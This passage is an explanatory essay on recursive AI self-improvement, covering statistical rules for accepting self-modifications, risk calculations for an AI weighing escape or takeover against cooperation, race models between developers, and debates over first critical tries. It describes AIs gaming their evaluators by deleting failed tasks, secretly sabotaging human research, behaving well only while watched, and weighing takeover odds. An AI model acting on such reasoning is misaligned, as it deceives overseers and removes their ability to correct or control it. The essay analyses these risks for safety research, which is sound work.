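Each later test gets a smaller share of the error budget and so needs more pairs to confirm an improvement. This increase is far smaller than the one caused by testing for smaller improvements. For the same 5-point gain, the tenth test needs about 13,100 pairs and the hundredth about 18,200.

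The formula is cautious because it assumes the results vary as much as possible. If the two versions get different results on only 10% of the tasks, a test that takes this into account can detect a 5-point gain with about 300 pairs. The 40 examples per round that Gao and colleagues used would still be far too few.

Turchin writes that to show a new version of a chess program is 1% better, a programmer needs more than 10,000 games against the old version, which takes a home computer about a day. He imagines a result of 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses. But if the two versions were equally good and there were no draws, the number of wins in 10,000 games would have a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. His result is therefore only one standard deviation above even, and an equally good new version would do at least this well about 16% of the time.

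If the new version's true win rate is 50.5%, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 62,000 games, or six days on the same computer, to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. This supports Turchin's point that testing can take up much of the time in self-improvement more strongly than his own figures do.

### What the budget saves and costs

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a program that calculates areas under curves. The program could change only the number of strips it divided each area into, so the researchers knew the true effect of every change. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A rule that used only a quick screening on eight tasks accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of the runs. With the error budget, this happened in none of the runs, and the program ended up solving 77.66% of its tasks instead of 75.82%.

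This gain of less than two points took 8.9 times as many test evaluations. Testing each change at the 5% level, without a shared budget, also avoided all errors and took slightly fewer evaluations. When the researchers required more accurate answers, even the quick screening led to no mistakes, so the extra testing had none to prevent. The experiment shows that proper tests can prevent many mistakes, but not that they need a shared budget.

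In a second simulation, with invented gains and losses, the budget did prevent more errors than separate tests. The system accepted a change that was not an improvement in at most 0.2% of runs with the budget, compared with up to 4% with separate tests. But nearly all of the additional errors prevented involved changes that had no effect, and the system made less progress with the budget in every setting. When even the larger gains were modest, it accepted an average of 0.3 improvements per run with the budget, compared with 1.3 with separate tests.

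One reason was the limit of 512 observations per test. In this simulation, a typical modest improvement that reached the test had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only a 5% chance at the stricter level allowed for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would have given it less than a 15% chance with so few observations. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under conditions like these, a system with a fixed budget will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually, though the proof gives no useful estimate of when.

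Good testing sometimes takes far less time than training. Wu and colleagues also used their method to train an image classifier, with candidates that differed in learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step of training. Lowering this rate raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the images used to choose the candidate and by 11.9 points in a test with 25,000 draws from a separate set, so the method accepted the change. A further reduction seemed to add 0.4 points, but in the new test only the candidate was right 401 times and only the incumbent was right 405 times, so the method rejected it. Each test took about half a minute, while the training took about four hours.

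### TRUST

Gao and colleagues propose a looser rule called TRUST, which allows some mistakes but limits the expected share of accepted updates that lower the system's true score by more than a tolerated amount. They prove that, under their assumptions, the rule keeps this share within the limit. In the main experiments, the limit was 30% and the tolerated loss was just under 10 points.

TRUST becomes less strict as it accepts more updates, because one mistake among ten acceptances is a smaller share than one among two. By default, it spreads the 30% budget evenly over 30 rounds, so each round gets 1%. The significance level for a round is this 1% multiplied by one more than the number of updates accepted so far. In the gambling picture, the first acceptance requires turning $1 into $100, and the second requires turning $1 into $50. A language model also reads each proposal and gives more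 of the budget to those that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the model judges poorly, because it must decide before the test begins.

The following averages cover all six combinations of model and task. PACE is a rule that tests each candidate at the 5% level without a shared budget.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted updates that were inferior | Improvements accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
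| Greedy | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 points |

TRUST reduced the share of inferior updates from 45.59% to 2.78%. Its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the greedy rule. But the greedy rule finished only about a point behind and was ahead in two of the six combinations. Its mistakes were frequent but mostly small, and it kept many more of the real improvements.

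The experiment made large early gains easy because the researchers had deliberately built weaknesses into the starting agents. One agent was instructed to answer every question with the first title it saw. A rule could do well by accepting a few obvious repairs and rejecting almost everything else. Real systems may have fewer such weaknesses, and a rule that rejects most small improvements could then do worse than other rules.

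The Statistical Gödel Machine did badly because 40 examples were too few for its test. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, a candidate had to beat the incumbent by 32 points in the first round and by 47 in the tenth. Gao and colleagues also tried a second version with a different test, but that version never accepted a candidate.

The 2.78% is an experimental result, and the theorem guarantees much less. TRUST did well with a tolerated loss of 10 points, but when the researchers set it to zero in one of the combinations, TRUST accepted no updates. At 15 points, 58% of the accepted updates were inferior. Tolerated losses can also add up. Five updates that each lower the score by 9 points would lower it by 45 in total, and none of them would count as unacceptable. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem in medical software, where statisticians call it bio-creep.

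The proof also assumes a limit on how much reusing test examples can inflate a candidate's score. Gao and colleagues chose a correction equivalent to 2 points but have no method for finding the right value from data. In their experiment with 20 fixed questions, the score on the reused questions ended up more than 26 points too high. That experiment was designed to be extreme, but it shows that the correction could be much too small for a system that learns a lot from its past tests.

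### Harms that the score leaves out

These statistical guarantees apply only to the score that the developers chose. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave the self-editing hyperagents tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for. The system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check, and its successors then wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks as well. A rule that measured only whether the code worked would have given no grounds for rejecting this change.

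Developers can add security tests and require every candidate to pass them, but they have to think of the danger first. They also need many tests if the harm is rare. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, they need about 30,000 tasks without a failure. An average score helps little, because a small gain on ordinary tasks can outweigh a rare disaster. Wu and colleagues state that their theorem does not limit catastrophic losses of this kind.

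### Protecting the evaluator

A system that can change its own test can improve its score without getting any better. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks can raise its score to 67% by deleting ten of the tasks it fails. Wu and colleagues therefore require a protected layer that no candidate may alter or bypass. It contains the evaluator, the test data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the remaining budget. Developers who want to change the evaluator need a separate argument that the new one is valid, because results from the old evaluator do not justify the replacement.

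This requirement limits how far the system can improve itself. A Gödel machine can rewrite even its proof searcher if it can prove the rewrite useful. But a Statistical Gödel Machine depends on somebody else to keep its evaluator good enough to judge increasingly capable candidates.

Locking the evaluator's code may not be enough either, because a self-improving system also influences the data it is judged on. For instance, it may write some of its own test cases or choose which tasks to attempt. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that most statistical guarantees assume that the data and evaluator do not depend on the learner. A system that breaks this assumption may still improve safely, but those guarantees no longer apply.

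Sengupta's design keeps the underlying language model fixed and allows changes only to the scaffold and to a small component that steers the model. Before accepting a change to the scaffold, it subtracts an allowance for how much the change may have altered the data. To calculate this allowance, the developers need a limit on how strongly changes to the system affect its data, and they may not know that limit. Sengupta leaves open whether the design as a whole is safe.

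The design also shows how easily people can skip careful testing to save time, even when no competitor is skipping it. Sengupta recommends that developers install the statistical check on scaffold changes before any other control, but left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long.

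## How much risk a self-improving AI would choose to take

Sengupta could leave out a slow safety check because people ran the experiments and could decide what to skip. An AI that controlled its own improvement would have to make such decisions itself, weighing each gain in ability against the chance of ruining itself. The simplest case is an AI that has no rivals and is in no hurry.

### An AI with no rivals

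Turchin gives a condition under which such an AI would leave itself as it is. He applies it to an AI that wants to take power from humanity, but the same comparison works for any goal that an AI might fail to reach. Let p₁ be its chance of success as it is, p₂ its chance of success after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ the chance that self-improvement does not destroy it. The AI will hold back if

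p₁ > p₂ × p₃.

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance after improving itself, but has only a 30% chance of surviving the improvement. Its chance of both surviving and succeeding, p₂ × p₃, is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. This is less than 0.3, so the AI does not improve itself. If its chance of surviving were 40%, the product would be 0.36 and the AI would go ahead, despite a 60% chance of destroying itself.

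The AI goes ahead with an improvement whenever the risk of destruction is below 1 − p₁/p₂, where p₁ is its current chance of success and p₂ is its chance after improving. If improvement would raise its chance of success to 90%, an AI that already has an 80% chance will accept a risk of up to 11%. One with a 30% chance will accept up to 67%, and one with a 1% chance will accept almost 99%. This is why Turchin expects a weak or threatened AI to gamble on large redesigns and a secure one to be careful.

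An AI can also stop partway. Suppose each improvement carries a 20% risk of destruction, and three improvements would raise the chance of success from 30% to 60%, then to 80%, then to 90%. The step to 60% is worth taking (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is more than 0.3), and so is the step to 80% (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, more than 0.6). The step to 90% is not (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, less than 0.8). The AI would therefore stop at 80%, having accepted a combined 36% risk of destruction from the first two improvements.

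"Destruction" has to include goal drift, because an AI whose goals change will no longer work towards the ones it has now. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares this to a brain implant that would raise a person's IQ but make them want to kill their loved ones. Few people would accept it. For everybody else, though, goal drift is more dangerous than a crash, because the AI is still running and may be more capable than before.

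An AI skilled enough to improve itself without goal drift may also no longer need to. KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, suggests that an AI clever enough to preserve its goals through a redesign could probably take over the world already. In Turchin's terms, p₁ would be high by the time p₃ was. This makes self-improvement less likely but is not reassuring, since the AI would hold back only because it was already dangerous.

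### Cooperation as a third choice

Turchin's inequality has only two outcomes, success and failure. He credits Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) with a more detailed version that also considers what an AI could gain by cooperating with people. An AI that might win a conflict, but cannot be confident of winning, may do better by cooperating for a smaller reward.

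*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon based mostly on Shulman's work, describes an AI confined to one computer. If it tries to escape, there is an 80% chance that it takes over the universe and a 20% chance that people catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a modest reward. Its choice depends on how much it values additional resources. An AI that wants a limited number of copies of some genome may prefer a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of the whole, because a trillionth is enough for all the copies it wants.

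An AI is risk-neutral if twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of a successful takeover would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. People might be unwilling to offer that much, and the AI might not believe them if they did.

A risk-averse AI would accept a smaller guaranteed share of resources than a risk-neutral one. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their square root, and its best chance of taking everything is 30%, as in the example above. It would then value a guaranteed 9% of the resources as much as the gamble, because √0.09 = 0.3. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their promise, they would have to offer 36%. Salamon notes that no deal is possible once an AI is more likely to win than people are to keep their word. Self-improvement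 raises the AI's chance of winning, so people would have to make a credible offer early.

### Salib's argument

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how an AI would behave, without assuming that it has feelings. The argument has three premises:

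1. An improved AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons that it threatens people.
2. An AI will probably recognise this threat before it learns how to remove it.
3. AIs that want to avoid self-improvement can work together to prevent it.

The usual argument for fearing advanced AI is that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Its makers would therefore have to solve the alignment problem, which means ensuring that its goals match theirs. Salib argues that the same reasoning applies when the maker is itself an AI. An AI that makes paper clips might build a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new AI might then take apart its maker's hardware for the metal.

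Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the original AI cares only about paper clips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of this goal will care only about its own paper clips, and the two will compete for metal. The original's real goal may also differ from the one its makers wrote down. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world with more chests than keys, and it learned to collect every key. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

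The same thing could happen again when an AI trains a successor. In Salib's example, the original learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. The successor, trained with the same reward, discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The factory's owner gets more paper clips, but the original AI doesn't get more of the bending it values.

Joshua Gans had used a formal economic model to reach a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In that model, a paper clip AI can improve itself only by switching on a specialised AI, such as one that accumulates power. The specialist would take all the resources for itself, so the paper clip AI never switches it on. Salib questions the model's assumptions that self-improvement must take this form and that the AI cannot solve the alignment problem.

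Salib's argument allows that an AI could eventually solve alignment, so whether it would hold back from improving itself depends on what it learns first. He considers all six orders in which an AI could learn to recognise the danger, to improve itself and to align a successor. He thinks it will most likely recognise the danger first, since nearly everyone can understand it and GPT-4 could already explain it. Improving AI is harder, and few people can do it. Nobody has solved alignment. An AI that learned these things in order of difficulty would, for some time, be able to improve itself but not to do so safely, and during that time it would hold back.

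Self-improvement looks most dangerous if the AI can align a successor before it can improve itself, because it would then never need to pause. Salib replies that this is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so if alignment is easier, they should soon be able to align it too.

Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". No such plateau has appeared so far, and AI now seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. But Salib excludes systems that are unaware of their own goals, and nobody has established whether current models have stable goals that they would protect. The evidence therefore counts against his forecast more than against his reasoning about AIs with stable goals.

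Such AIs would also need to stop each other. Salib thinks that they could cooperate more easily than people do, because they may be able to show each other their code, or predict each other's decisions if they are copies. There might also be very few of them at first. They could also sabotage human research by corrupting data and adding bugs, to prevent people from building a superintelligence that threatened both AIs and humans. One of Salib's readers doubted that this would last, because an AI that secretly sabotages its makers' work has already escaped their control and would start improving itself as soon as it learned to do so safely.

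### Objections to Salib

Several readers replied that an AI could improve itself a good deal without risking its goals. It could get faster processors and more memory, learn more about the world, or use narrow AI systems as tools. It could also make copies of itself and delete each one after its task, so that none has time to drift far from the original goals. One reader compared this to a person who would hesitate to alter the basic workings of their brain but would happily connect it to a calculator or a search engine. These safer changes might make the AI clever enough to check riskier ones.

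Salib accepts that some changes are safer but expects them to bring smaller gains. He adds that even making an AI much faster might change its priorities, because a mind that runs much faster than the world around it faces different choices. An AI could rely on backups only if it left an unchanged copy of itself in charge of restoring them and the new version could not overpower that copy.

Experiments with coding agents partly support Salib's critics. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved greatly without any change to its language model. However, the permission checks that language models had edited seemed safe until the rules changed, so an AI may also misjudge which of its changes are harmless.

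Another objection is that an AI may not care whether its goals survive. KvmanThinking argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve it, because a version with a different goal would do little to achieve the present one. Other commenters answered that this assumes the AI has a stable goal. Language models can appear to have different values in different contexts. faul_sname gave the example of an agent asked to speed up a program for graphics chips. It will typically reorder the calculations and test the result. It is very unlikely to check whether the program will help train a rival and sabotage the work if so.

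An AI that does care about preserving its goals may still fail to do so. Earlier theoretical work had found that an ideal agent will keep its goals if it judges every possible future by the goals it has now. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) examines agents that are not ideal. An agent's future goals stay aligned if it only lacks knowledge, but if it sometimes fails to choose the best action, self-modification can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially. As an illustration, an agent that lost 5% of its remaining alignment at each change would have about 60% left after ten changes and 8% after 50.

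The AI's caution may also change. Pu and colleagues warn that a revised method of self-improvement may relax its rule for accepting changes or try kinds of change that the earlier method excluded. An AI that refuses risks above 1% could therefore produce a successor that accepts 10%. It is not yet known whether safeguards would survive many such revisions.

Finally, an AI might solve its own alignment problem before people solve theirs. Salib describes the two problems as roughly equally hard, which would give people "a fighting chance". But an AI may have an advantage, since it can run copies of itself and test them thousands of times. If it learned how to pass on its own goals before people learned how to give it theirs, it would lose its reason to hold back. The pause Salib describes is therefore useful only if people use it to solve their problem first, and he acknowledges that they could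 waste it by building superhuman AI themselves.

### Races between AIs

An AI with rivals may lose if it waits to prove that each change to itself is safe, Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Self-improvement races*, an essay on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The changes an AI can prove safe are a small part of all those that would probably work, so an AI willing to use the others has more to choose from and can improve faster. Besides the limits that Rice's and Löb's theorems place on proof, Oesterheld cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that for many complex systems there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them.

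Suppose there are 50 possible improvements, each of which makes an AI 5% more capable, and the AI can prove that ten are safe. Those ten would make it 1.6 times as capable, and all 50 would make it 11.5 times as capable. If each of the 40 unproved changes has a 1% chance of altering its goals, making all 40 gives a 33% chance that its goals change. A rival that wants to keep up has to take the same risk. The two are then equally capable, as they would have been if both had made only the ten proven changes, but there is only a 45% chance that both have kept their goals.

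Oesterheld compares this to an arms race in which two countries develop AI as fast as they can and spend almost nothing on safety. He expects races between AIs to be worse in one respect. Most people want fairly similar things, so a country may prefer an enemy's victory to an AI that nobody controls. AIs' goals could differ much more, which would give each AI less to lose from a risky change.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of beating its rival if it is careful and a 50% chance if it is reckless, but recklessness has a one-third chance of changing its goals. The AI values its own victory at 1, a victory with changed goals at 0, and its rival's victory at v. Being careful then has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.8v, and being reckless about 0.33 + 0.5v, so the AI does better to be reckless if v is below about 0.44. It will take the risk if it sees no value in its rival's victory, but not if it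 values that victory half as much as its own.

Oesterheld allows that AIs may be better than people at communicating and negotiating compromises, which agrees with Salib's third premise. Both arguments depend on abilities that nobody has yet seen in AIs with a lot at stake. AIs could presumably also use better communication skills to deceive each other.

### The one AI that goes ahead

One AI willing to improve itself may be enough for self-improvement to go ahead, even if nearly all others hold back. faul_sname argued that if 99 of 100 AIs refuse to build a more capable successor because it might not share their goals, the remaining one will build it, perhaps because it doesn't care what its successor wants or wrongly believes the successor will share its goals. A commenter on *No basic AI drives*, an online discussion, likewise thought the relevant question was whether at least one early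 AI would improve itself, not whether AIs in general would.

Small chances add up over many AIs much as they do over many changes to one AI. If each AI independently has a 1% chance of going ahead with a risky change, the chance that at least one does is 10% with ten AIs and 63% with a hundred. Identical copies would probably decide alike, so adding more of them would make little difference. The calculation also assumes that the careful AIs do nothing. They could stop the reckless one if they noticed in time, which would be easier if they controlled most of the computing power.

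People can have the same effect as the reckless AI. Josh Snider, who took part in the discussion with KvmanThinking, expected that once AIs can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. A company that wants a better model can choose a system that is willing to help, or train a reluctant one to be willing. An AI's own attitude to risk may then matter less than that of the companies and governments competing to develop it.

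### Conitzer's game

Conitzer studied this competition with a simple game, in which two companies or countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does so and an expected damage of r to both. Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so that the damage to each is 2r if both start. Company A then gets the following:

| | Company B starts | Company B holds back |
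|---|---|---|
| Company A starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Company A holds back | −r | 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 − r by starting, and the same is true for B, so both companies will start if r is less than 1. They are better off for it only if 1 − 2r is positive, so r must be below ½. At r = ¼, for example, each ends up with ½, and neither has any interest in an agreement to hold back. Other people might want one, because somebody who suffered the same damage without sharing in the benefit would lose ½.

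If r is between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company does better by starting but both would be better off if neither did. At r = ¾, each company loses ½ when both start. They could avoid this by agreeing to hold back, but a company that broke the agreement would gain ¼ while the other lost ¾. An agreement therefore needs a way to detect violations and a penalty of more than ¼. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty has to be more than ½.

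If r is above 1, starting harms even the company that does it, so the companies don't need an agreement as long as both know this. At r = 3/2, a company that starts alone loses ½, and if both start, each loses 2. But one company might underestimate r. If it believes r is ¾, it will start whatever the other does, and its mistake will harm the other. In this case, sharing evidence about the risk would help more than threatening punishment.

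Conitzer then assumes that the risks do not add up at all. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, so a second attempt adds no danger. The damage to each company is then r whether one or both of them start. At r = 3/2, A gets:

| | Company B starts | Company B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company A starts | −½ | −½ |
| Company A holds back | −3/2 | 0 |

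The game now has two equilibria, outcomes that neither company can improve on by changing its own decision alone. A should hold back if B does, but start if B starts, because the danger then exists anyway and A may as well have the benefit. Conitzer thinks this is close to an argument people actually give for going ahead.

He compares the companies to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other loses nothing more by doing the same. It would be strange for both to end up lighting candles, but they might if they had always lit tiny ones and then only large ones were available. AI companies are similarly used to everybody pushing ahead, and may continue out of habit when the danger is much greater.

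An agreement would be easier to maintain in this game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since neither company wants to break it while the other keeps it. But each needs to be confident that the other will keep it. If A thinks that B will start with probability q, A's expected loss is 3q/2 if it holds back and ½ if it starts, so it will start if q is more than one third. In general, the threshold is (r − 1)/r, which is 90% when r is 10. Greater danger makes the agreement less fragile, provided that both companies recognise the danger.

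Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two assumptions. If a second attempt adds half as much damage as the first, both companies benefit from starting when r is below ⅔, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ⅔ and 1. Between 1 and 2 there are two equilibria, and above 2 neither company should start, whatever the other does. The kind of agreement they need therefore depends on how large the risks are and how much they overlap. Conitzer thinks nobody understands the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to know what r is.

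### Polborn's model

In Conitzer's game a company only chooses whether to start, but in practice it can also choose how many precautions to take. In Polborn's model (*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, 2025), each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any developer exceeds an unknown limit, a catastrophe strikes all of them. The overall risk therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

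If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and developer i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α),

where x_i measures how loose its restrictions are and α how much an advantage in strength matters. When α is close to 0, everyone has nearly the same chance. When it is very large, the strongest almost always wins. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1.

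A developer that is more careful than the least careful one lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions to match the least careful developer's. All the developers are therefore equally reckless in any equilibrium in which they do not choose at random, even if some care much less about winning than others. How reckless they are depends on the developer with the highest π, since it is the most tempted to go further. Extreme recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, but Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium.

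In a version where the risk rises in proportion to x, the probability of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

P = 1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

unless the technology's maximum risk is lower than this. Take two developers for whom a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as winning is good (π = 0.01), and let α be 3. The probability of a catastrophe is then 0.7%. If one of them is replaced by a developer with a π of 0.1, it rises to 6.7%, exactly as if both were that reckless. If α is 30, so that a small lead nearly decides the contest, it is 42%, although both developers would still regard a catastrophe as at least ten times as bad as winning is good.

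More competitors make the outcome safer. With π at 0.1 and α at 3, the probability falls from 6.7% for two developers to 2.6% for ten, because a developer with many opponents improves its chance of winning less by loosening the restrictions a little. This holds only if the newcomers are no more reckless than the existing developers. If one of the ten has a π of 0.5, the probability is 11%. A larger group is more likely to include such a developer, as in the argument about the one reckless AI in a hundred.

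In Polborn's model, an agreement that leaves out the most reckless developer is unlikely to help much. The agreement's members would be tempted to loosen their own restrictions, for the same reason that Conitzer's neighbours both light candles. An agreement to share the benefits of AI more equally might work better, because it would make a technical lead less valuable. The model represents this as a lower α. With two developers and π at 0.1, reducing α from 3 to 0.3 lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 6.7% to 0.7%.

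## Errors that cannot be undone

In Polborn's model a catastrophe ends the competition, so no developer can learn from it where the safe limit was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which he defined as events that would wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. With such risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time, so they have to foresee the danger without ever having seen an example of it.

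Bostrom doubted that people would be good at this, because their habits and institutions for handling danger come from long experience of disasters that left survivors. His earliest man-made example was the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. No experiment could test this safely, so they relied on calculation, which correctly showed that the fire would not spread. Nine years later, American designers calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of fifteen million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium in its fuel would hardly react. Calculation can replace a trial, but a mistake in the calculation may stay hidden until someone runs the trial.

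### Two lost spacecraft

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the same point to AI in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Two of his main examples are space probes, because engineers cannot physically reach a probe to repair it after launch.

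Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, partly avoided this problem because it could receive new software by radio. The lander worked for six years, but by then its battery was wearing out. On 11 November 1982 controllers sent an update to keep the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage, and the update accidentally overwrote software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

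The radio link let engineers repair many kinds of fault, even though the lander itself was still out of reach. But a fault that cut the link left them as helpless as if they had never had the link. Yudkowsky compares it to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold the plane up but do not make it weightless. The self-editing program that Yin and colleagues built sometimes stopped itself in a similar way, but its makers could restart it.

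Viking was still a success. NASA had planned for about 90 days of work on the surface, and it lost only an old lander with a failing battery to the bad update. The ability to repair most faults is very valuable when the faults that can't be repaired do this little damage.

NASA launched Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, in September 1992 and permanently lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that valves leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour during the flight, and that the vapours collected in the pipes and exploded when controllers readied the engine for arrival. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, had flown other probes, and could test a spacecraft in a vacuum chamber. But no chamber on Earth could reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Investigators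 also thought that NASA had relied too much on equipment designed for satellites orbiting Earth, which had a different job.

NASA could try again because the loss had hurt nobody. It put most of the same instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. That probe was lost in a similar way to Viking. In 2006 controllers wrote some data to the wrong places in its memory, and a few months later the error left a battery overheating in the sun and the antenna pointing the wrong way.

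### What Yudkowsky claims

A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Yudkowsky wrote about the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He accepts there that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, though some readers took him to mean that they could learn nothing. He also does not say that alignment would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

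He also accepts that many mistakes will be harmless. A shoe company can try many designs but usually goes bankrupt only once. Similarly, people may recover from thousands of small errors with AI and still have only one chance at the project as a whole. The disaster can also develop slowly, as in Mars Observer, where the vapours had eleven months to build up.

He claims that people need a theory of how to survive a system that is able to kill everyone. In his view, they can base it only on trials of systems that lack this ability, since any other trial could kill everyone if it went wrong. The theory then has to hold the first time a system with this ability exists.

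Such a system would differ from the earlier ones in its opportunities as well as its skill. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot overpower people, and may behave well for that reason alone. A strong one may conclude that it can. Yudkowsky compares relying on a weak AI's good behavior to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. An honest person will repay the ten dollars, but so will a thief who is waiting for the chance to steal more.

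### The case for learning beforehand

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

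Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems. They already have small models of alignment failures to study, and they know they have not yet met existing standards for understanding the inside of a neural network. He also sees no reason to expect a sudden leap from weak AI to strong. Developers would keep training their systems as ability gradually rose, and could compare each system with one that was only slightly weaker. He thinks that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal.

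An AI that behaves well only because people are watching is the hardest case for this view, since its good behaviour would be misleading evidence. Christiano thinks that researchers can study this deception in advance. The other problems matter only if they solve it, and they can then go on to study those. Sam Marks, now a researcher at Anthropic, added that AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it. People would catch some of the early attempts, and these trials would fail without killing anyone.

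Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, uses the term for the first time that AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People could therefore stay safe by keeping AIs out of that position or by making sure that AIs in it do not try. Carlsmith wants to prevent any single AI system from ever being in that position. He thinks it would be harder to keep AIs as a group out of it if superhuman AIs worked throughout the economy, because many of them together might have the power that none had alone.

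Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions close enough to the real ones. In May 1969, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. When Apollo 11 followed two months later, only the final descent, the landing and the take-off were new.

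For AI, a rehearsal like Apollo 10 would need a system that could take over the world but would do no harm if it tried. Developers can only imitate this, for example by giving an AI a false opportunity to escape and watching what it does. Developers learn something from the test only if the AI mistakes the opportunity for a real one, and a more capable AI is likely to be better at detecting that it is false.

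### How much carries over

The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still be true of strong ones. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter complained that the essay gives no argument that could settle the question. Another replied that Yudkowsky had always asked whether people would learn enough, while his critics kept answering that people would learn something.

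The disagreement depends on whether dishonest borrowers repay small loans less reliably than honest ones. Suppose that honest people repay ten dollars 99% of the time and dishonest people 95%. If a borrower is equally likely to be either, one repayment raises the probability of honesty only from 50% to 51%, but a hundred independent loans, all repaid, raise it to 98%. Many weak tests can therefore add up to strong evidence. But if dishonest people also repay small loans 99% of the time, repayments can't distinguish the two groups, however many loans are made. Christiano and Marks expect misaligned AIs to show at least slight signs of misalignment in small matters, while Yudkowsky fears that the capable ones won't.

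People may also learn a great deal from weaker systems and still miss a fatal flaw in a superintelligent one. If a superintelligent system would have ten separate fatal flaws, and work with weaker systems gave people a 90% chance of finding and fixing each, they would have only a 35% chance of fixing all ten.

Christiano's gradual path makes each step smaller, but an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even when its ability rises smoothly. An AI that wants power and judges its chances correctly has little reason to act until those chances are good. An AI that overestimates its chances, like Marks's clumsy deceivers, will act too soon and reveal the problem.

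In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Marks restated his view that there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at every level of AI capability, and that people can substantially reduce the overall probability by using weaker systems to prepare for stronger ones. They can study how the weaker systems fail, make society harder to attack, and have the systems do as much alignment research as possible. This works better if people have more time with each level and if neighbouring levels are more alike. Marks complains that Yudkowsky often describes how such preparation could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons to think it would help.

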